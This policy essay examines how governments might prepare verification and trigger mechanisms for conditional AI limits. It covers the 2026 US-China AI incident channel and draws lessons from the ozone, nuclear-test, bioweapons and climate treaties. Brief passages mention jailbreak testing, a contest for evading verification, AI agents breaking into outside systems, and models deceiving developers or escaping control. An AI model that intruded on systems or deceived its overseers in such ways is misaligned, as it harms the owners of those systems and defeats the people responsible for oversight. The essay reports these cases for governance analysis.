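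The earlier worked example illustrates the potential value of better verification tools. Suppose verification has only a 0.5 chance of working today, and promises still have a 0.85 chance of holding. Binding now then has an expected cost of 21.5, more than the 20 for doing nothing, because the government bears the cost of a limit that will probably fail. Preparing has an expected cost of 9.95 if research raises the chance of verification working to 0.85 before the danger arrives, and 14.5 if research achieves nothing. The 0.5 is invented, and verification might be more likely to work for a blunt halt, but on these numbers it makes sense to start the research now, even for people who expect much of it to fail.

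Governments could also get some of the access they need without first agreeing on limits. IFP proposes that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. It also proposes a contest in which teams run real AI work on small clusters under mock agreements about what they may do, and win prizes for cheating undetected or catching others. National AI institutes could enter. If Chinese teams took part, each country could test its tools against people who might later try to defeat them. But both countries would have reason to keep their best ways of cheating secret, so a tool that worked in the contest might still fail under a real treaty.

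## What shared testing and incident channels have built

Before anyone can verify that a state is obeying a limit, something has to bring the limit into force. In most conditional designs, that trigger is either a test result that several countries accept or an incident that one country reports to another. Governments have practised shared testing since 2024, and the United States and China agreed on a way to report incidents in September 2026, but neither arrangement could yet support a binding limit.

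### The network of AI institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its founding meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. The founders were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China was not among them. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes had already dropped the word "safety" from their own names. The new name fairly describes the members' joint work, which is mostly working out how to test models.

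They have done this through joint exercises, of which the first three were:

| Date | Led by | Models | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | The United States, Britain and Singapore | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Academic knowledge, false statements about a supplied text, and ability in several languages |
| February 2025 | Singapore | Two models with public weights | Safeguards against five kinds of harm, in ten languages |
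| July 2025 | Singapore for data leaks and fraud, Britain for cybersecurity | Models with public weights and closed ones | AI agents carrying out tasks from public benchmarks |

The 2024 exercise was a pilot meant to expose problems in the testing methods. The testers found that small differences in how they ran a test could change the result, as could the techniques engineers use to make a large model run faster or on fewer chips. An agreement that restricts a model after a bad test result would therefore have to specify which version of the model to test and with what settings.

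In February 2025 the testers gave the two models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The languages ranged from English, French and Mandarin to Swahili and Telugu, for which developers have much less training data. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. The safeguards varied in strength by language and kind of harm. An AI model and human reviewers both graded the answers, and the AI grader was more reliable in some cases than in others. The testers concluded that they needed translations adapted to each culture and clearer instructions for the human graders.

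Agents are even harder to test consistently, because the result also depends on the software around the model, the number of attempts it gets and how long it is allowed to work. In the July exercise, the institutes therefore focused more on how to run such tests than on the scores. The American institute did not take part in either of the 2025 exercises.

Differences of this kind matter most when a model scores near a trigger's threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a limit starts when a model solves at least 50 of 100 tasks, and that the model has a 60 percent chance of solving each one. Two institutes that run the test identically will disagree about 3 percent of the time through luck alone on whether the model reached the threshold. If one institute's setup lowers the model's chance of solving each task to 52 percent, they will disagree about 31 percent of the time. The developer's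 government would prefer the lower score.

The institutes could fix much of this by agreeing on one set of software and settings, and on a rule for repeating close results. That would cost little compared with inspecting data centres, and the three exercises are useful practice for it. But the exercises did not test whether one country would accept another's finding that an unreleased model was dangerous, as the Conditional AI Safety Treaty would require.

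### Who lets the testers in

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. The British institute also relies on voluntary arrangements with developers. When the two institutes examined o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet that year, they ran separate but complementary tests. This covered more ground than duplicate tests would have, but neither institute was systematically checking the other's results.

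The EU has a stronger legal basis for testing, since its AI Office can now demand access to evaluate a general-purpose model. But the AI Act generally does not apply to research and development before a model goes on the market, and a trigger meant to stop training or a company's internal use of a model requires testers to have access before then.

Voluntary access probably works as well as it does because the test results have few consequences. A company gets free help from testers with security clearances and can say that a government has examined its model. If a bad result could halt its next training run, the company would have a reason to delay access, offer an older version or refuse. To keep that access after attaching a limit to the present arrangements, governments would first need to make it a legal duty, and the United States and China would each have to do so for their own companies.

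### From Geneva to Claude Mythos

China is not part of the network, so the two leading AI powers have communicated mainly through diplomacy. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Woodside, California, in November 2023 to start talks on AI, and their delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

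The two presidents did reach one agreement that November in Peru, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They set up no way to check this, but it was the first time the two countries had agreed on anything about the military use of AI. The agreement may have been possible because neither wanted to let a machine make that decision anyway. Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue, but says it did not seem particularly interested.

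That changed in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos and restricted access to it because it could break into computer systems. As Trump prepared to visit Beijing in May, American officials told the Los Angeles Times that both governments were alarmed by the model and that they were exploring an emergency channel. Daniel Remler, who had taken part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, said that many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair".

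Mythos gave Beijing a more concrete reason to talk than the Americans had offered in Geneva. China's leaders could doubt that a model would escape human control and still worry about an American model that could break into their banks' computer systems. But a better American model also makes a shared limit look more like an attempt to keep China behind. The Los Angeles Times pointed to the opposite danger, that Beijing would use its weaker position to win concessions. Washington now believes that earlier agreements, such as the one on China's entry into the World Trade Organization, put American companies at a disadvantage. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, saw "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on AI governance.

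### What the two governments agreed in September

On 20 September, after talks in New York with the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. His reason, quoted in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026), was that the "No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers" should become more transparent to each other. China's state news agency reported only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI". *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Americans had kept chip export controls out of the proposal. This at least prevented a repeat of the Geneva meeting, which the controls had dominated.

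Trump and Xi approved the idea at the White House later that week. The American fact sheet, summarised by Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, lists an incident channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which was to hold its next meeting by November. "Super intelligence", or SI, is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The Chinese foreign ministry described the same arrangements but called the dialogue the "China-US AI Dialogue", as reported in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

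The difference in names is harmless in an exchange of views but could cause problems in a treaty, where one government might claim that a rule about superintelligence covers only models far beyond today's.

### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent set out the American plan for the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The two sides would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", and set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes him saying "we should harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

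The talks on testing and incidents do not commit the United States to restricting what its companies may build. They come "without a commitment to slow AI development", according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). An exchange of best practices does not oblige either government to run the tests, show the other its results or hold back a model that fails.

Bessent also left open whether the channel existed yet, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). His agenda was an American one, and China's public summary of the September agreement mentioned neither testing before release nor human control, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes.

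A Chinese account of the agenda was more demanding because it included consequences for failing to report incidents, which Bessent had not mentioned. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites people involved in the Chinese side of the negotiations. It says the two sides should first agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control. They should then settle which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what happens if a side fails to do so. The post also argues that governments need a record of past incidents to learn how the risks develop, which would make the channel useful even in a year without a crisis.

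### What Shenzhen produced

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. According to the Chinese readout, summarised in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, they pledged greater cooperation on AI and promised an action plan for stable relations in general. They announced no major breakthrough. At the APEC leaders' meeting the same day, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

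The next day, back in Washington, Trump told reporters that AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". In September he had said he was reluctant to add any. But KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody has explained what the guardrails would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

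Bessent also said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he described a narrower agreement, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first wording would require a person to approve the choice of every target, while the second could allow a person to approve an operation and leave the targets to a machine. By 28 November neither government had explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

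The military agreement is the closest the talks have come to a limit, and it extends the agreement reached in Peru beyond nuclear weapons. But it covers how armed forces use AI and would not stop anyone from training a more capable model.

The promised exchange between officials was a separate meeting. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from a Taiwanese news group, reported that the two sides had set it for 27 November and were preparing it within their trade consultations. Bessent and He had led the first round in September. Gilad Abiri proposed in a 24 November opinion piece in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), that the governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. That would bring the talks closer to the subject of a binding limit. It remains unclear whether the officials met on the 27th and, if they did, what they decided.

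### Which incidents, who answers, and what happens next

Experts disagree about which incidents one government should report to the other. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that a likely threshold is an AI agent getting unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

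In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. If this had happened to a Chinese government website, Triolo's threshold would have required Washington to report it, but Chan's probably would not have.

The lower threshold would bring more reports, many of them trivial, but each would give the two sides practice. It would also fit the channel's purpose better, because a government that finds a foreign agent in its systems needs to know whether it is under attack before the damage is done. Christopher LaRoche made this point in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as reported by The Straits Times. He considers a hotline a step in the right direction but finds it unclear how either government would convince the other that such an intrusion was not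 deliberate.

The governments have not said who would answer the call. Triolo thinks the job needs technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulators. In the same debate, Melanie Sisson of Brookings says an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. So far economic officials have run the talks. The AI institute is the obvious American choice for the technical work, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before the leaders met. Chinese officials might hesitate to tell another office of that department about a failure in one of their best models.

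What happens after an alert is equally unclear. The country that receives a warning might want the model's name, the addresses it attacked from, or proof that someone has switched it off. Each would help that country defend itself but also reveal something about the other side's technology. Triolo says that the channel could be useful in tense periods but that its survival will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

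### Reporting duties at home

Triolo also argues that each government would first need a domestic system that requires major AI companies to report serious incidents to it. The two governments could then agree on which reports to pass on.

The attack on Hugging Face shows why the order matters. OpenAI's security alert came eight days after its agents broke in. If their target had been a Chinese company, Beijing would have seen an intrusion from American servers, and the White House could not have explained it because OpenAI did not yet know about it. A hotline would have helped only after OpenAI had detected the attack, understood it and told the government.

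American law covers only part of this. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will require reports within 72 hours starting in January 2027. Because these reports go to the states, the federal government would still need a rule that gets them quickly to whoever staffs the channel. Fifteen days is far too long when another country is deciding whether to retaliate. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. That rule may cover a break-in by an AI agent, but it would not clearly cover a model that deceived its developers during a test without attacking anyone.

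Domestic duties would be worth having even if the talks with China collapsed. They would also show whether each government intends to use the channel, since a government that never asks its companies about incidents has little to report.

### Could a limit follow?

An incident channel could supply one kind of trigger. If the two countries agreed on what counts as a serious loss of control, a treaty could require a pause after a confirmed incident of that kind. But the country whose model caused the incident would usually have to report it. If reporting halted its own leading company's work, it would have a strong reason to stay silent or call the incident minor. Negotiators could reduce this problem by having a report start only an investigation, with a pause to follow if investigators confirmed a serious incident or if a government had concealed one. Both conditions would require inspectors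 in addition to the channel.

The American government does not describe the channel as a step toward international limits on AI. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that "there's no turning back" and that the best protection against foreign AI was for American laboratories to keep their lead, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026). On this view, dialogue makes an accidental conflict less likely while the race continues. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship can bear. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

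For now, the channel is better seen as an end in itself. It would be worthwhile even if AI never needs a limit, because a misread accident between nuclear powers could be disastrous. The network of institutes is closer to the preparatory capacity that supporters of the conditional position want, since its members are learning to compare measurements. But China is not a member, and the network has taken a less ambitious name while models have become more dangerous.

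Sisson thinks even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. The most valuable modest agreement would probably be a written list of reportable incidents. It would restrict nobody, so both governments could sign it while rejecting limits, and it would give them a first shared definition of danger. An early opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet again. But the two countries' trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and the same officials handle trade and the AI talks, so a new dispute over chips or tariffs could end the discussion before the governments have defined an incident.

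## What earlier treaties show about preparing first

Governments have often set up research, monitoring or a general agreement years before accepting binding rules, as they did for ozone, nuclear tests and climate. Some of the rules that followed worked, and others never took effect. With biological weapons, governments agreed to a ban first and tried to add verification later. Each case shows what capacity existed before the limits, what moved governments to act, how long they took and what they achieved.

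### Ozone: a convention without limits, then limits

Manufacturers once used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a theory that CFCs rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. The UN's environment programme adopted a plan for research and monitoring in 1977 and decided in 1981 to draft a convention, according to IISD's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*.

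Twenty-eight countries, including most CFC producers, signed the resulting Vienna Convention in March 1985, Kuthunur writes for History.com. They agreed to cooperate on research but accepted no binding limits, which disappointed many people at the time, according to IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*. But they also told the UN programme to start negotiating a protocol, a further treaty that adds specific duties to a general one, with a target date of 1987.

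Two months later, British scientists reported in *Nature* that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their production and use of the main CFCs by the late 1990s.

The ozone hole can't fully explain this speed, though it is the usual explanation. As EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* points out, the decision to negotiate came before the *Nature* paper. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that delegates left the hole out of the talks because nobody had established its cause. The aircraft measurements that tied it to CFCs came out two weeks after the signing. The hole did alarm the public, and it probably mattered most for the later phase-out of CFCs. Once scientists had confirmed the cause, governments agreed in 1990 to eliminate CFCs by 2000,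 and in 1992 industrial countries brought the date forward to 1996.

Substitutes made limits on CFCs affordable and easier to agree on, but companies needed to expect limits before they would finish developing the substitutes. DuPont, which had about a quarter of the CFC market, identified HFC-134a as a replacement in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth. It then largely stopped this work because customers would not pay more for a substitute while CFCs remained legal. DuPont resumed in 1986, when regulation looked likely again.

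American industry changed its position in two steps. In September 1986 DuPont and the main industry group supported an international limit on the growth of CFCs. A lawsuit had obliged the American environment agency to decide whether to regulate CFCs at home, and the companies preferred a rule that also bound their foreign competitors. A DuPont spokesman said that year that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation", according to *This Day in History*. The company still opposed deep cuts. It waited until March 1988, six months after the Montreal signing, to promise that it would stop making CFCs.

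Nobody can say exactly how much each cause contributed. Judging by the dates, the threat of American regulation and the prospect of substitutes did the most to make a first treaty acceptable to industry, while the ozone hole added public pressure and later helped turn a partial cut into a phase-out. CFCs also brought in only about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue, so the company could give them up without risking its future.

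The rules worked. Developing countries, which had more time, ended almost all their CFC production by 2010, and the amount of CFCs in the air has been falling since about 2000. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Air samples had revealed undeclared factories, and the emissions fell after this became public.

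### Nuclear tests: a working network without a treaty in force

In 1957 the United States carried out the first fully contained underground nuclear explosion. The American atomic energy agency, which ran the test, at first greatly understated how easily others could detect it. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) recounts that the agency said instruments had detected the explosion no more than 400 kilometres away, then changed the figure to 3,700 kilometres after seismologists protested.

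Experts from East and West met in Geneva the next year. They agreed that instruments could readily detect explosions in the air and the sea. Underground explosions were harder, because they can look like earthquakes. The experts discussed a network of about 170 monitoring posts, which was never built. It would have left some events unexplained and in need of inspection. Soviet experts expected about 20 such events a year and American experts about 100.

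In July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain took less than two weeks to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. The treaty is an encouraging precedent for the conditional position, because years of technical work had already shown which limits governments could verify without inspectors. But the nuclear powers went on developing new weapons by testing underground.

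By the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor underground nuclear tests as well as the American government had wanted in 1963, but governments still did not ban them. The difficulty of verification had been a real obstacle, though removing it was not enough to produce a ban.

Two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded in 1973 that occasional expert meetings would achieve nothing. Their idea for a permanent group became the Group of Scientific Experts, which governments set up in Geneva in July 1976. Its members, mostly seismologists from both sides of the Cold War and from neutral countries, worked out where to put stations, what data to exchange and who should analyse it. They then began worldwide trials in 1984, 1991 and 1995. At first, analysts read the seismograms by hand and sent summaries by telex. By the second trial, stations were sending recordings by satellite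 to data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia.

*Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017), by VERTIC, a British organisation that studies treaty verification, credits the group with keeping the idea of a test ban alive when there was little or no political interest in one. Dahlman concluded that experts can do this work even if governments have made no commitment to negotiate. That supports starting AI verification research now, whatever the US and Chinese governments think of limits.

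The treaty talks opened in January 1994 because the Cold War had ended and Moscow and Washington had suspended their tests, not because of new evidence of danger. The talks ended in August 1996 without the consensus that the Geneva conference required, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote on 10 September (IPPNW, *30 years later*, 2026). The talks had taken 32 months, and by then the experts' network was already in its third trial.

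The treaty then stalled because it takes effect only when 44 named countries, those that took part in the conference and had nuclear reactors, have all ratified it. Britain, China and Russia, among others, did not want to give up testing permanently while India, Pakistan and Israel remained free to test. The condition was meant to make the ban complete, but it gave each of the 44 a veto. If each had an independent 98 percent chance of ratifying, the chance of all 44 ratifying would be only 41 percent.

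Nine states whose ratification is needed for the test ban treaty to enter into force have not ratified it, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty had 179 parties by September 2026 but was still not in force. At least six of the nine had sent scientists to the expert group, including the United States, China and the Soviet Union, Russia's predecessor, but years of shared technical work did not secure their ratification.

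The Montreal Protocol had a much easier condition for taking effect. Eleven parties that together used two-thirds of the world's controlled chemicals had to ratify it, and it took effect in January 1989. This rule ensured that the limits covered most use of the chemicals without letting any small user block them. An AI treaty would need both the United States and China to join, but not every country with a large data centre.

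The monitoring system for the nuclear test ban treaty works even though the treaty is not in force. *Less testing was a choice. So is the future* (Floyd, 2026) describes more than 300 stations and laboratories that can detect an explosion equivalent to 500 tons of TNT, about 3 percent of the Hiroshima bomb. They detected every test that North Korea declared. Countries carried out more than 2,000 nuclear explosions before 1996 and fewer than a dozen since. The treaty does not deserve all the credit for this decline, because the largest nuclear powers had mostly stopped testing before it opened for signature. Floyd also runs the treaty's organisation, which may colour his account.

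Because the nuclear test ban treaty has not taken effect, members cannot demand on-site inspections to settle suspicions about very small explosions. AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026) reports that American officials have voiced concerns about Chinese and Russian activities since 2019. In late 2025 Trump accused both countries of testing, which they deny, and said he had told the Pentagon to start testing "on an equal basis".

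### Biological weapons: a ban without verification

Governments agreed in 1972 to ban biological weapons, and the ban took effect in 1975. Tucker notes in *The Fifth Review Conference of the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention (BWC)* that it had no formal measures for checking compliance. The Soviet Union helped write the convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the other members had no inspectors to send.

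In 1991 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention asked government experts to study, on scientific and technical grounds only, how to verify the ban. The Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts' *Report* (1993) evaluates 21 measures, including satellite surveillance, declarations, interviews, sampling and permanent monitoring by instruments. The experts agreed that no single measure could reliably distinguish forbidden work from permitted work. A vaccine plant, for example, grows dangerous microbes for legitimate reasons. Some measures were more effective in combination, and the experts concluded that some of the 21 would strengthen the convention.

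The experts also had results from two trial inspections, one by the Netherlands and Canada at a large vaccine plant and one by Britain at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. All three countries reported that the inspectors' access had not compromised trade secrets. But many measures depended on agreed lists of organisms and quantities, which they found difficult to draw up. Negotiators who want to define a dangerous AI capability face much the same problem.

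Negotiations on a verification protocol began in 1995. By 2001 the chairman had reduced a 343-page draft full of disputed passages to a 218-page compromise. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected it and said that no changes could make it acceptable.

His reasons, given in the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), deserve attention from anyone designing AI inspections. Chemical weapons need certain ingredients that only a limited number of recognisable plants make, so inspectors can list the plants and visit them all. An undeclared plant is suspicious. But almost any sizeable biological laboratory could be used for weapons work, and Mahley put the number of relevant sites in the United States alone "in the thousands, if not the tens of thousands". Inspectors would therefore visit a nearly random sample of sites from a nearly random list, mostly in countries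 that nobody suspected. Inspections would also risk exposing the secrets of companies and American defence laboratories.

According to Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*, few governments had expected Washington to reject the whole format of the talks as well as the text. *A Turning Point to Nowhere?* (Rissanen 2001) describes how the last session ended in August without even an agreed report on its own work. In December the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and the members suspended their review conference.

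The United States was not the only obstacle. Mahley complained that some delegations wanted to abolish export controls among members and remove the protection for trade secrets. Some observers think the talks would have failed anyway. In August 2026, members of a new working group were still disagreeing over controls on transfers of biological materials and technology, with five negotiating days left to finish their report, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

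This case is a warning for people who want to ban first and work out the inspections later. Fifty-four years after signing, the members still have no way to verify the ban. The ban still has some value, because no government today openly claims a right to biological weapons. The case is also a warning for supporters of preparation, because a careful expert study can lead to nothing if a powerful government decides that what the checks would reveal does not justify the burden on it.

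Under Mahley's distinction, training a frontier model today is like making chemical weapons, because it requires a large, recognisable site. As training needs fewer chips, it will become more like making biological weapons, which doesn't require such a site.

### Climate: preparation without sufficient limits

The UN climate convention of 1992 is the best-known framework convention, a treaty in which governments accept general obligations and specify them in later protocols. Its members set out to stabilise greenhouse gases in the atmosphere but did not say at what level, or who had to cut how much. They had plenty of scientific capacity, because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had been assessing the evidence for them since 1988.

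The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set the first binding targets. Industrial countries agreed to bring their emissions about 5 percent below the 1990 level, on average, in the years 2008 to 2012. China and India had no targets. To take effect, the protocol needed ratification by industrial countries responsible for 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, which accounted for over a third of those emissions, refused to ratify in 2001. The protocol then could not take effect without Russia, which did not ratify until late 2004. It came into force in February 2005.

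Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each government chooses its own target and must report on its progress, but has no legal duty to reach the target. The agreement took effect in less than a year, which suggests that governments move faster when they give up little. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments on AI similarly promised to set their own thresholds.

Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now well over 50 percent higher than in 1992. People who suspect that preparing first serves to delay limits have good reason to cite this record. The scientific reports became steadily more certain and more alarming, but none of them brought a limit into force, because governments had never agreed on what finding would trigger one.

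Supporters of conditional limits can answer that the climate convention had no trigger, so its record does not show how a treaty with one would work. The agreements may also have led governments to subsidise more solar and wind power, which may have kept emissions from being even higher.

José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, favour a framework convention for AI and suggest how to keep it from becoming too vague. Its drafters would list the planned protocols at the outset, set a timetable for negotiating each one, and settle how to verify and implement them. States that joined might gain access to markets. A timetable helped in the ozone negotiations. Climate negotiators also set one in 1995, giving themselves until 1997 to agree on targets. They met the deadline, but their protocol did not cover most of the later growth in emissions.

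| Case | Capacity before the limits | What moved governments | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Research plan in 1977, Vienna Convention in 1985 | Likely American regulation, substitutes, and alarm about the hole | 10 years from the research plan to limits | Almost all CFC production ended |
| Nuclear tests | Expert group from 1976 | The end of the Cold War | 20 years to a treaty, which is not in force 30 years later | Very few tests, but no binding global ban on underground ones |
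| Biological weapons | No verification when the ban began, then an expert study in 1992 and 1993 | Doubts about compliance moved members to seek verification | 10 years from the decision to study verification to collapse | A ban that nobody can verify |
| Climate | Scientific panel from 1988, convention in 1992 | Growing evidence and public pressure | 5 years from the convention to Kyoto, 13 until it took effect | Higher global emissions |

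### Which of these advantages AI has

Only a few producers of frontier models and advanced chips matter, as was true of ozone-depleting chemicals, and this is an important advantage for an agreement. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it, which gave them a reason to join. Access to advanced chips could give countries a similar reason to join an AI agreement, though a weaker one as China learns to make its own.

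Advanced AI mostly lacks cheap substitutes, and in this respect it is closer to fossil fuels than to CFCs. Households did not care which chemical cooled a new refrigerator, and DuPont could sell the replacement for CFCs. Nothing yet replaces a more capable model for a company or army that wants to be ahead of its rivals. Customers could keep using existing models, and narrow systems could do some of the work in medicine or engineering. These would soften the loss, but the leading companies would still give up the product on which their value depends.

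The harm from AI is only partly visible. The attack on Hugging Face did little damage, and people drew opposite conclusions from it. The ozone hole was easier to agree on, because scientists could measure it every year and show it on a map. It also grew gradually enough for governments to respond after they saw it, whereas they might not have time to respond after a model escapes control.

Outsiders could also detect CFC production and nuclear tests from far away, by sampling the air or monitoring seismic waves, but an AI training run emits no comparable signal.

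### How much four cases can prove

These are four well-known cases out of hundreds of treaties, so we can't use them to estimate how often preparation succeeds. They probably make preparation look more effective than it is, because historians write less about preparations that never led to negotiations. The cases are also not independent, since climate diplomats deliberately copied the ozone model.

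The ozone treaty succeeded when substitutes, few producers and visible harm were all present, so it cannot show which of them was necessary. Three factors, each present or absent, can combine in eight ways, and four cases can cover at most half of them. Nuclear testing also had few producers and visible harm, in the form of fallout, but governments banned only the tests that caused most of the fallout and continued the others for decades. This suggests that these two factors are not enough when governments believe their security depends on the activity.

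None of the four cases involved a technology that might speed up its own development, which matters most for timing. Governments took 30 months to get from the Vienna Convention to the Montreal Protocol, and another 15 before the limits had legal force. If they started at the end of 2026 and moved as fast, they would sign AI limits in mid-2029 and bring them into force in the autumn of 2030. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI research to be fully automated before either date.

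AI would also change during the talks. At the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, the compute needed for a given capability falls to about a sixteenth in 30 months, so a compute cap that was right when negotiations opened would be far too loose by the signing. The Montreal Protocol on ozone has a partial answer to this kind of problem. A large enough majority of its members can tighten the cuts for chemicals already on the list, and the change binds every member without new ratification. Members of an AI treaty would need a similar power and would have to use it much more often.

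The 1963 test ban is the more hopeful comparison. Negotiators finished it in less than two weeks because they limited it to what each side could already check, and it took effect within three months. The closest equivalent for AI might be a halt to the largest training runs. But by 1963 governments had argued about test bans for years, and a crisis that nearly ended in nuclear war had just frightened both leaders into wanting an agreement.
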